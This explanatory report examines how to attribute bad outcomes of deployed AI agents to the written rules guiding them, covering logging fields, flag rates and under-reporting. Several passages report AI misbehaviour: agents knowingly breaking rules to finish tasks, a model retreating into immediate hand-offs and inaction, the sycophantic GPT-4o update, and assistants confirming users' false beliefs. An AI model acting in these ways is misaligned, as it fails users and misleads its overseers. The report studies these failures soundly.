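# Tracing bad outcomes of deployed AI decisions to the rules behind them

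## What is a bad-outcome rate per rule?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as those for looking up an order, paying a refund or passing a customer on to a human. Many deployed agents work under written rules. These can come from a constitution (a general document about how the model should behave), a company's operating procedure, or a list of lessons that engineers add to the prompt after earlier mistakes. Here, a rule is a single written instruction from any of these sources, and a principle is a broadly worded rule, such as "be honest".

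The bad-outcome rate of a rule connects that instruction with what happened afterwards. One takes every decision (a single action or reply) in which the rule played a part, counts those that ended badly, and divides:

*bad-outcome rate = bad outcomes among the rule's exposures ÷ number of those exposures*

An exposure is a decision in which the rule played a part. This can mean either that the rule was in the agent's input or that it changed what the agent did, and the choice determines which decisions count in the rate's denominator. A bad outcome is a result that a review against a stated standard confirms as harmful or wrong. Because reviews take time, an operator may have to start from flags, which are users' unchecked reports that something went badly, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint or an appeal. Dividing flags by exposures gives the flag rate, which is quicker to obtain than the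 bad-outcome rate but is weaker evidence of bad outcomes.

A rate per rule is useful because a failure rate for the whole agent gives little idea of what to fix. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for Keeta, the food-delivery platform of the Chinese company Meituan. Five rounds of training reduced the agent's share of confirmed bad cases from 6.42% to 1.97% on a fixed test of 559 simulated conversations. The final rate amounts to eleven conversations, but it doesn't show which of the agent's procedures they fall under, or whether one procedure accounts for most of them.

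### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

A written rule can influence an agent's behavior through training, as Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes. A model writes a reply, criticizes it against written principles and revises it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the revised replies. A model then compares pairs of new replies, and the developers use these comparisons to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. After training, the principles affect the model's behavior even when no one shows them to it.

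Developers now publish long documents of this kind. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for model behavior in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with cultivated judgment. The contrast matters for counting exposures because listing the decisions that fall under a rule is fairly easy for "pass every report of an injury to a human" and much harder for "be thoughtful".

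The other route is the prompt. Keeta's agent reads its business rules in its input each time, and the owners of those rules revise them on their own schedule, so a deployed model has to follow each new version from the text alone, with no change to its weights. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, point out that for many closed commercial models the system prompt may be the only route open to a deployer. Their method combines the two routes by training a model to reason about whatever principles the prompt supplies, including ones absent from its training.

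Attribution means assigning responsibility for a failure to a rule or some other component. It is much easier for rules written in a prompt than for principles trained into a model. An operator can delete one sentence from a prompt and run the same case again, but removing one principle from a trained model in a comparable way requires training it again.

### Following a rule and getting a good result

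Whether the agent followed a rule (compliance) is a separate question from whether the decision turned out badly (outcome). Published figures for individual rules mostly measure compliance. A good example comes from *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method in which a model drafts a reply, scores the draft against each principle in its prompt, and rewrites it if any score is too low.

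The researchers wrote two constitutions, one of twelve principles and one of ten, and ran three models on 500 test prompts for each constitution. A larger model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on every principle. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation, and a principle's violation rate is the percentage of replies that violate it. Averaged over the twelve principles, the rate for GPT-4.1-mini was 7.7% with the principles simply placed in the prompt and 3.5% after the rewriting step. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it fell from 47.3% to 13.3%. The scoring model's judgments of whether a reply violated a principle matched those of human raters 81% to 89% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

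These rates per rule have a clear denominator, but they don't measure outcomes. For example, one of the principles requires the model to work major events of U.S. history into its replies. When a parent asked how to get a child to do chores, a small Mistral model gave its own draft the lowest score on that principle, then added a passage about families in the Great Depression. The addition fixed the violation but seems unlikely to help the parent. Bell and colleagues chose odd principles on purpose, to test instructions that the models' training had not covered, and they state plainly that they measure conformance.

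The developers' own tests also measure compliance. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, graded OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec and found compliance between 72% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur in real use. In one test, the developer limits the model to a single haiku per response, the user asks for three to choose from, and the model passes if it writes one. *SpecEval* (2025), by outside researchers, also scores compliance statement by statement. It audited 16 models against their makers' published statements, and the highest average was 84%. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, identifies significant gaps even in the evidence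 on compliance.

Benchmarks that grade both compliance and outcomes suggest that a compliance rate can't stand in for an outcome rate. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in fields such as banking and insurance, and graded the final state of the records separately from the steps taken to reach it. Of 840 runs, 69.3% ended in the right state, but only 13.8% did so with every required step completed. An agent might file a customer's payment dispute correctly but never mention that the bank also needs written confirmation. The grading is strict, since one failed item of any severity fails the run. The gap is smaller on *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act for patients. There, 46.7% of runs reached every required outcome, and 33.8% did so without breaking a procedural rule.

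Some violations in such counts hardly matter to a customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had a perfect outcome score. But by far the most frequent violation across that model's runs was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

Agents can also follow the rules and still fail. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials that contained one, yet fully succeeded in only 66.8%. Training can widen this gap. *RLVP* (2026) rewarded a model for the outcome and penalized it for breaking rules along the way, which greatly improved outcomes where following the rules was part of succeeding. On an airline customer-service test with generic rules, the same training pushed the model towards inaction, which breaks few rules. Jiang and colleagues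 saw a similar problem when one training method produced a model that handed conversations to a human in the first turn. Its bad-case rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than that of the version they deployed, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. A standard for bad outcomes therefore has to count cases where the agent failed to help.

### How a failure can relate to a rule

Take an invented agent that answers the customers of a food-delivery company. Four of its rules matter here. A de-escalation rule covers angry users. An injury hand-over rule passes any report of an injury to a human. Under a photo rule the agent asks for a picture of damaged items before it pays, and under a small-refund rule it pays small claims without questions. When one of this agent's decisions goes wrong, a rule may stand in any of these relations to the failure:

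| Relation to the rule | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke it | A customer reports a burn; the agent pays a refund and closes the case | Train the model, or enforce the rule in software |
| The agent followed it, and the rule was wrong | The agent pays the same account its twentieth small claim this month | Rewrite or drop the rule |
| The agent misread it | An order never arrived; the agent asks for a photo of the damage | State the rule's scope more clearly; train the model if the text is already clear |
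| It conflicted with another rule | A cheap dessert arrives crushed: ask for a photo, or pay at once? | Write down which rule takes precedence |
| It did not exist | The customer received a stranger's order, address label included | Write a rule |
| It was irrelevant | The customer sends the photo and the upload tool loses it | Fix the tool and leave the rules alone |

Jiang and colleagues sort their confirmed failures in a similar way. They use model errors as training material, send wrong or ambiguous procedures back for revision, and send tool or routing faults for repair. If the judge model reached an unsupported verdict, they discard the label and recalibrate the judge, which keeps its mistakes out of a rule's bad-outcome rate. A timeout or missing file produces no quality label.

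Real cases are harder to sort than the table makes them look, because a rule the agent knowingly broke can pass for one it overlooked or misunderstood, and the repairs differ. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models in 97 workplace scenarios where an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. When instructed to keep going until the task was done, the models broke a rule in an internal document in 43.6% of runs, but only in 8.5% when the user stated the same rule in the request. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations, the text of the rule had appeared before the agent first used a work tool, so poor visibility was not the reason. In 87 of 98 violations that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule down in its own reasoning before breaking it. Clearer wording would probably do little to prevent such violations, while moving the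 rule into the instructions might help a lot. The scenarios force the conflict, though, so the percentages don't show how often an ordinary support agent does this.

A failure is easiest to miss when the agent followed a rule that was itself wrong. In one conversation that Jiang and colleagues trace in detail, a customer in Saudi Arabia had canceled a late order and still had no refund more than an hour later. The look-up tool returned no order number. The procedure then allowed only one reply, a request to pick the order from a list, and the list suggested an order from a different merchant. The reviewing model classed the conversation as expected behavior, which it was under the procedure. The record stops before the customer picks an order, so the outcome is unknown. But if customer after customer gave up at that list, a review that judged conversations only against the written procedure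 would still find nothing wrong, and the rule's bad-outcome rate would stay at zero. The review also needs a standard that doesn't depend on the rules, such as whether the company paid money it should not have, an injury went without follow-up, or a refund never arrived.

In their other conversation, the bad outcome had two causes. The customer had paid for an order from one merchant, but the agent reported on a three-day-old order from another. The customer corrected it, but the confirmation card still showed the old order. The agent isn't allowed to reuse the previous order's result after such a correction under the procedure, so the reviewer confirmed a bad case. But the look-up tool had also returned the old order again. Someone must still decide whether to count the case against the rule, the model or the tool, and each choice leads to a different repair.

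### One month of the delivery agent

Suppose the invented agent makes 100,000 decisions in a month and receives 600 flags. Its log also records when it applied each rule.

| | Decisions | Flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 100,000 | 600 | 0.6% |
| De-escalation rule | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% |
| Injury hand-over rule | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |

The de-escalation rule has five times the overall flag rate. It accounts for a tenth of the decisions but half of the flags, and its rate is about nine times the 0.33% rate among the month's other 90,000 decisions. The injury rule also looks bad, at more than three times the overall rate, but it has only four flags, compared with the 1.2 expected at the overall rate.

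The figures show where users complained, but nobody has checked whether the de-escalation rule's 300 complaints were justified. The agent applies that rule to people who were already angry, so it may look bad because it handles riskier cases, a problem called confounding. A manager might well rewrite this rule first, though the table doesn't establish that it is at fault. The injury rule's four flags may be due to chance, or they may come from four hurt customers who waited too long for a human. The small-refund rule could have a very low flag rate and still be the most expensive mistake on the list, because few people complain about refunds given without questions.

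We can't tell from the 3.0% flag rate whether the 10,000 angry customers would have sent more or fewer than 300 flags without the de-escalation rule.

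## What has to be recorded about each decision?

The delivery agent's log, as described so far, records that a decision took place, which rules the agent applied and whether a user flagged it. That is enough to calculate a flag rate. To find out whether a rule caused a failure, the operator also has to see the agent's inputs and rerun the case with one thing changed. Prompts, models and order data change within weeks, so the operator has to save this information when the agent makes the decision.

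| Field | Contents | What the operator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Everything sent to the model, including tool descriptions and generation settings | Replay the decision |
| Model version | The exact model that answered | Separate the effect of a new model from that of a new rule |
| Rule text and version in force | The company's official wording at that moment | Judge the decision by the right text, or compare two wordings |
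| Rules served | The rules in the input | Compare decisions made with and without a rule |
| Rules judged applicable | The rules that cover the case, according to a reviewer or judge model | Find cases where the agent ignored a rule |
| Rules cited | The rules the agent named | Test the agent's explanation against a replay |
| Action | The reply or tool call, or the choice to do nothing | Establish what the agent decided |
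| Tool results | What each tool returned | Tell a poor decision from a sound one based on false data |
| Probability of any random choice | The chance of this customer getting this version, or of this decision entering the audit sample | Weight an experiment or audit correctly |
| Outcome key | An identifier shared with the refund, complaint and appeal systems | Connect a later outcome to the decision |

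The record has to include the exact input, because a chat transcript leaves out the instructions and tool results that the customer never sees. Jiang and colleagues keep each request to the Keeta agent word for word, including the procedure text and the generation settings. Before they train on a failure, they run the same model on the same request to check whether the error comes back.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) uses an invented case to show how such detail exposes a mistake. A system marked a change to a clinical trial's registry entry as important, under a rule that covers only changes made after the trial starts enrolling patients. The record included the rule, the date of the change and the trial's later planned start date, so a reader could apply the rule and see the error.

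Automatic checks on the format of a record catch much less. A schema that Brandes had written earlier accepted a record with all 19 fields meant to explain the decision left blank. Another invented record reported a split vote as unanimous and passed all four of Brandes's checks. Finding that falsehood takes a second log from a different source. This is a good reason to have the software around an AI agent write most of the record, instead of relying on the agent's own account.

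The action field needs an entry even when the agent does nothing. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI facilitator for group discussions that chooses at each turn whether to speak or stay silent. The system stores the choice, the reasons and the rules the facilitator cites. A judge model compares the action with one produced under the previous set of rules, and labels each cited rule helpful, harmful or neutral. If the log left out the silences, the judge could not label a rule harmful for keeping the facilitator quiet at the wrong moment.

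The probability field matters once an operator starts experimenting. Suppose the operator removes the photo rule for a random tenth of calm customers and a random half of angry ones. The decisions without the rule will then include a larger share of angry customers, who complain more anyway. An analyst who knows the probabilities can correct for this by giving each decision a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the customer would get the version they got. A decision without the rule then counts ten times for a calm customer and twice for an angry one. The same weighting works for audits, where a reviewed decision that had a 1-in-100 chance of review counts as 100 decisions.

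### Served, applicable, cited and decisive rules

A rule can be involved in a decision in four ways. It is *served* if its text was in the agent's input, and *applicable* if it covers the case, whether or not the agent noticed. It is *cited* if the agent named it, and *decisive* if the agent would have decided differently without it.

Suppose an angry customer reports that a cheap dessert arrived crushed. The delivery agent apologizes, refunds the customer immediately and notes that it followed the de-escalation rule. The operator then replays the case several times, leaving out a different rule each time. The agent asks for a photo when the small-refund rule is missing, and gives the refund in every other replay.

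| Rule | Served | Applicable | Cited | Decisive for the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Injury hand-over | Yes | No | No | No |
| Photo | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Small-refund | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the payment turns out to be a mistake, the agent's own note points to the wrong rule. Rewriting the de-escalation rule might change the apology, but the agent would still pay.

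The list of fields doesn't include whether a rule was decisive, because nobody can observe that at the time. Finding out requires replaying the decision without the rule, often several times, since a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. Removing one rule at a time can also miss shared responsibility. If either of two rules would have led to the payment on its own, the agent still pays when one is removed, so neither looks decisive.

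The definition of exposure can greatly change a rule's flag rate. Suppose all four rules are in the prompt for each of the month's 100,000 decisions. If being served counts as exposure, every rule has 100,000 exposures, 600 flags and the same flag rate of 0.6%, so the rates can't be used to compare the rules.

The earlier figures of 10,000 exposures for the de-escalation rule and 200 for the injury rule count only the decisions in which the agent applied the rule. They leave out cases where the agent should have applied a rule but didn't, such as when a customer reported a burn and the agent gave a refund instead of following the injury rule and bringing in a human. To find these cases, a reviewer or judge model has to decide which rules the agent should have applied, without relying on the agent's view.

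A principle trained into the model has no "served" entry in the log because its text isn't in the input. The log shows only which model answered. The operator has to use a judge model to identify the cases the principle covered, so the judge model's errors affect the count of covered cases, which is the denominator.

In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) studied a similar task. GPT-4.1 matched passages from online platforms' terms of service to the EU's content moderation categories. On a sample of 75 passages, a human annotator agreed with only about 30% of the categories the model assigned. Agreement was 75% for harm to civic discourse, 67% for unsafe products, and 12% for a catch-all category covering any other breach of the terms. The study used only one annotator, who had no formal legal training, so some of the disagreement may be human error. Still,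 a principle such as "be thoughtful" is more like the catch-all category than a ban on unsafe products.

### Connecting a complaint to a decision

A complaint often concerns a whole conversation, but to calculate a complaint rate for each rule, the operator has to attach it to one decision. Suppose a conversation contains eight decisions. In the third, the agent refunds the wrong order, and in the last, it says goodbye. The customer notices the error two days later and complains. If the operator attaches the complaint to the last decision, the goodbye is blamed for the wrong refund. If the operator attaches it to all eight, one failure is counted eight times, and rules that had nothing to do with the refund look worse.

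Jiang and colleagues confirm a bad case only when the reviewer can point to a single faulty turn, and they assemble an evidence package for tracing its cause. To turn a failure into training material, they locate the decision by the identity of the request and the exact logged output, because its position in the conversation is unreliable. Their exports can contain several copies of one conversation, saved at different lengths, and they keep only the most complete. Keeping every copy would mean counting the same exposures repeatedly.

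Some complaints will never match a single decision. The operator should report how many there are, since silently dropping them lowers the measured rates.

Outcomes also arrive late. Suppose users complain about 1% of an agent's decisions, with half the complaints arriving in the first week after the decision and half in the second. Today's log then shows a complaint rate of 1% for decisions made two weeks ago and 0.5% for those made one week ago. A manager who rewrote a rule in between would see the rule's complaint rate halve even if the rewrite had no effect.

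The usual remedy is a fixed follow-up window. With a window of 14 days, the analyst counts only outcomes that arrive within 14 days of a decision, and leaves out decisions that are less than 14 days old. Old and new decisions then have the same amount of time to go wrong. However, the operator has to wait two weeks before judging a new rule.

A window that suits one rule may be too short for another. A customer can give a rude reply a thumbs-down within a minute, but may not notice a missing refund until the next bank statement. A seven-day window would therefore make the refund rules look safer than they are compared with the de-escalation rule. The operator can make the window long enough to capture the slowest outcome that matters, or report a separate rate for each type of outcome.

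### Which version of the rule?

Suppose the company lowers its limit for paying refunds without questions from €10 to €5 on the 15th of the month. An €8 refund paid without questions on the 10th followed the rule, but the same refund on the 20th broke it. A reviewer who had only the current version of the rule would call both violations and blame the agent for obeying the earlier one.

Jiang and colleagues therefore judge each failure by the procedure in force when it happened. When they write a corrected reply for training, it also follows that procedure, even if the company has since changed it. Their training data mixes failures from several versions of the procedure so that the model learns to follow whichever version it receives.

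The record should hold both the official version of the rule and the text the agent received, because the two can differ. If the company changed the refund limit on the 15th but an old prompt stayed in use until the 17th, the agent followed its instructions but the refunds it paid in between broke company policy, and the fault lies in the rollout.

To learn whether the new limit improved outcomes, the operator has to calculate the rate of bad outcomes separately for each version of the rule, using the same definition of a bad outcome for both. If that definition changed along with the rule, the operator could learn little about the customers from the comparison.

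### A public record of decisions and rules

Content moderation provides a large public example of such records. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give that user a statement of reasons. It also sends a version without personal data to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. Its front page reports about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated.

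According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, each entry gives the type of restriction, its date, the facts behind it and a category of violation. It also shows whether the decision rests on the law or on the platform's own terms, which clause the platform relied on (here called a cited rule) and why the content broke it. Other fields record the use of automation and the platform's identifier for the decision.

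However, the entries can't be used to calculate a bad-outcome rate for each clause. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. A reversal is a useful sign of a wrong decision, but the database has no field for reversals, so it doesn't show which clauses the reversed decisions cited. The database also covers only restrictions, so it omits harmful posts that platforms wrongly left online.

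Many entries don't explain how the rule applied. Brandes used a language model to code 25 statements from 25 platforms and checked the coding by hand. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the mandatory field for the facts. The sample is small, but it shows that platforms can fill in a mandatory field without giving the required information.

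The categories are also a problem. Ranucci and colleagues point out that any breach of a specific ban in a platform's terms is also a breach of the terms. A platform can therefore often accurately choose either a specific category or the catch-all. The catch-all is currently the most common category in the database. The Commission separately keeps dated versions of the platforms' terms, so a researcher could look up the text in force, but only if the statement identifies the clause.

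The counts are doubtful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the same eight platforms' summary reports. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions that it took on its own initiative to enforce its terms on user content, but the database held only 170,000 statements for such actions. X reported 20.87 million such actions but submitted no statements for them. Facebook's figures were much closer, at 184 million and 172 million.

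Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data which source is right or why the sources disagree. The gaps are so large that an error in the denominator alone could make a rate calculated from the database wrong by a factor of a hundred. Delays add to the problem, with a median of 17.6 days between a decision and its submission for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires far less detail in logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record, among other things, the time of each use and the input that produced a match. The article doesn't mention the instructions behind a decision, so a log could comply and still be useless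 for calculating a rate for each rule.

This duty hasn't started yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards. Companies that use these systems will then have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide.

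Two related duties already apply. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data on their systems after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for products in Section A of Annex I. The same date appears to hold for Annex III. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the amendment did not change the Act's general start date, except for provisions with their own dates. Providers therefore seem to have to monitor their systems more than a year before the law requires those systems to keep logs.

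The delivery agent is probably not high-risk. Annex III doesn't list ordinary customer service, and under the amending law, a system meant only for user assistance doesn't perform a safety function. Its operator would keep detailed records for practical reasons.

### Privacy

The exact input is the most useful field for finding a cause and also the most sensitive. The delivery agent's inputs contain names, addresses and photos, and the injury cases include health information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as they need it for that purpose. The regulation sets stricter conditions for health data.

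The DSA database avoids most of this problem because its entries, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, contain neither personal data nor the moderated content. Statements stay searchable for 180 days, and the public can download the daily files for 540 days. Because the content is missing, an outsider can read which rule a platform cited but can't look at the post to check whether it applied.

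An operator with its own logs can store the exact inputs separately from the rest of the record. It can limit access to the inputs to a few reviewers and delete them once the follow-up window and any review have ended. It can keep the rule versions, action codes and outcomes longer, although data protection law can still apply to a log after names are replaced with codes. Once the inputs are deleted, the operator can still calculate rates but can no longer replay the decisions, so it has to run any test for decisive rules before then.

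## How well do user reports track bad outcomes?

Once the log connects each flag to a decision, the operator can calculate a flag rate for every rule. A flag on a bad outcome needs three things, however. The decision has to turn out badly, the user has to notice, and the user has to take the trouble to report it. Some users also report decisions that were perfectly sound. This gives:

*flag rate = bad-outcome rate × probability of reporting + false alarms*

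The probability of reporting is the chance that a bad outcome leads to a flag. If half of customers notice a certain mistake and a fifth of those complain, the probability is 10%. False alarms are measured as the number of flags on sound decisions divided by all the rule's exposures.

The operator sees only the flag rate, and it can put two rules in the wrong order. Take the delivery agent's photo rule and small-refund rule, leaving out false alarms:

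| | Photo rule | Small-refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-outcome rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Probability of reporting | 30% | 5% |
| Flag rate | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Bad outcomes in 10,000 exposures | 50 | 200 |
| Flags in 10,000 exposures | 15 | 10 |

The small-refund rule is four times worse than the photo rule but looks better in user reports. When the photo rule goes wrong, a customer with a ruined dinner gets no refund, knows it, and can get money by complaining. Errors under the small-refund rule usually benefit the customer, who then has no reason to complain. Both rules have flag rates far below the agent's overall 0.6%, so a manager who starts with the most-flagged rules would not get to either for some time.

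The photo rule draws more reports even though the small-refund rule fails four times as often, because customers are six times as likely to report a photo-rule failure. Correcting both rates for a typical level of under-reporting wouldn't change their order, since it divides both by the same number. The operator needs a separate reporting probability for each rule, which it can't estimate from flags alone.

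False alarms can make up a large share of a rule's flags because sound decisions are so common. Suppose one in a thousand customers whom the agent treated correctly under the photo rule complains anyway because they resent having to send a picture. That adds about ten false flags to the fifteen genuine ones, so 40% of the rule's flags are false. Reviewers can remove false flags by checking each one, but they can't add the failures that nobody reported, so confirmed flags give only a minimum for the bad-outcome rate. For the small-refund rule, ten confirmed failures in 10,000 exposures show that the rate is at least 0.10%, but the true rate is twenty times that.

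### How many users report anything?

Very few users of AI systems rate what they get. *UXBench* (2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants and found 65 uses of the dislike button, or 0.16% of sessions. The same sample contained 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones and 199 complaints in words. The researchers say users seldom rate because a rating does almost nothing to help them finish their task. If the delivery agent's customers clicked dislike at that rate, the injury hand-over rule, with 200 exposures a month, would get about one dislike every three months.

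*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives somewhat higher figures for Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google. Developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 replies, which was 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. The researchers instead estimated satisfaction from the wording of the developer's next message. This covered the roughly 67% of conversations in which the developer wrote more than once.

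These signals give an operator many more cases to look at, but they are more ambiguous, since a person may repeat a request just to get a second version. They also still depend on the user noticing a problem.

Users who give ratings aren't representative of all users. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. Most ratings were positive, and they clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that people mostly rate after a strong experience.

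By contrast, hospital staff gave mostly negative ratings in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022), which studied automatic alerts at two large US health systems. Staff could rate each alert by clicking a smiling, neutral or frowning face. They rated 0.03% of alerts at one system, where 59% of ratings were negative, and 0.003% at the other, where 80% were negative.

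The two systems also had a comment box for staff overriding an alert. Staff entered text on 1.8% and 0.9% of alerts, about 65 and 300 times as many responses as the faces got. Rubins and colleagues suspect that the box got more responses because it was already part of the staff's work. Many of the comments weren't complaints, though. Some explained an exception, such as a patient going home that day.

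How often people report depends a lot on where the report button is. An operator who redesigns the complaint screen can change every rule's flag rate even if outcomes stay the same. If the app asks for a rating only at the end of a conversation, rules that apply near the end may collect more flags than rules that apply at the start.

### The scale of under-reporting in medicine

Researchers have measured how often drug side effects go unreported, but a comparable figure for AI agents is hard to find. Drug regulators rely partly on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) pooled 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and compared the results with the official reports. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported.

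In the middle half of the studies, the share of reactions that went unreported ranged from 82% to 98%, so 100 reactions would produce between two and 18 reports. That ninefold gap is wider than the sixfold gap between the photo rule and the small-refund rule. Such variation can distort comparisons between drugs, whereas a steady 94% would do little harm because every drug would lose the same share of its reports. Some of the gap comes from differences in how the studies searched, so it probably overstates how much reporting varies between drugs.

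The evidence is mixed on whether people report serious cases more often. In five studies of general practice, the median share of drug reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% for serious reactions.

*Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, a comparison at a Chinese hospital, shows a steeper difference for cancer drugs. Over the same period, staff who actively looked for side effects found 160, while voluntary reports captured 50. For mild reactions the counts were 95 and 15, and for severe ones 20 and 15. If the reported cases were all among those the staff found, people reported 16% of the mild reactions and 75% of the severe ones. Voluntary reporting also took 6.5 days longer on average to detect a reaction.

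A rule that causes many small harms could therefore easily look safer than one that causes a few large ones. That may be tolerable if the operator cares mainly about large harms. It is a problem for the small-refund rule, where each mistake costs little but together they add up to a large loss.

Reporting habits also change over time. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes a rise in reports in the European Medicines Agency's database. The rise seems to come mainly from patients and others outside the health professions, who reported more non-serious reactions after a change in the law. The higher count therefore may not mean that medicines became more dangerous.

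### Bad outcomes that users rate highly

Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to a conversation that may have harmed them, which is worse for an operator than silence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Examples include an assistant confirming a user's belief in a surveillance plot, or writing every message in a courtship word for word.

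The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and kept almost 90% of those it should have kept. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe for each kind of distortion. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, a fairly lenient standard with only four steps. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe category, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

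To measure user approval, the researchers used a separate dataset of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The pattern held across subject areas, so it isn't simply a result of people rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

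The researchers also looked for signs in the text that the potential harm had actually happened. Approval was again above the baseline where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below it where they had acted against their own values or taken over a moral judgment that wasn't theirs. This fits the requirement that users have to notice the harm. Someone who regrets sending an AI-written message knows that something went wrong, while someone who now believes in the plot may be grateful for the help. However, part of the contrast comes from the method, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one of the signs for detecting the second group.

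The result also doesn't give a flag rate, because it compares thumbs-up with thumbs-down only among people who rated, and the number who didn't rate is unknown. If users rate emotional conversations more often than others, those conversations could have a high share of thumbs-up and still produce more thumbs-down per thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues also could not learn how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The data do rule out the assumption that users generally dislike these conversations and mark them down.

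### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into the same problem with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Models also get rewards for other things, such as being correct or following the Model Spec. The company believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

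Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Training on thumbs ratings had helped to produce the fault, so a test that counted those ratings was unlikely to catch it.

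The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the checks before release measured it. An operator who looked only at ratings would have concluded that the rule was working.

It is less clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations played a part. Its account doesn't compare the update with a version that left out the thumbs reward. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the mistake to giving short-term feedback too much weight and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

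Long-term measures may not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlates with measures such as whether users keep coming back. But a user may come back every day to a chatbot that keeps confirming their false belief.

More carefully collected preferences seem to track bad outcomes slightly better than raw ratings do. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite them.

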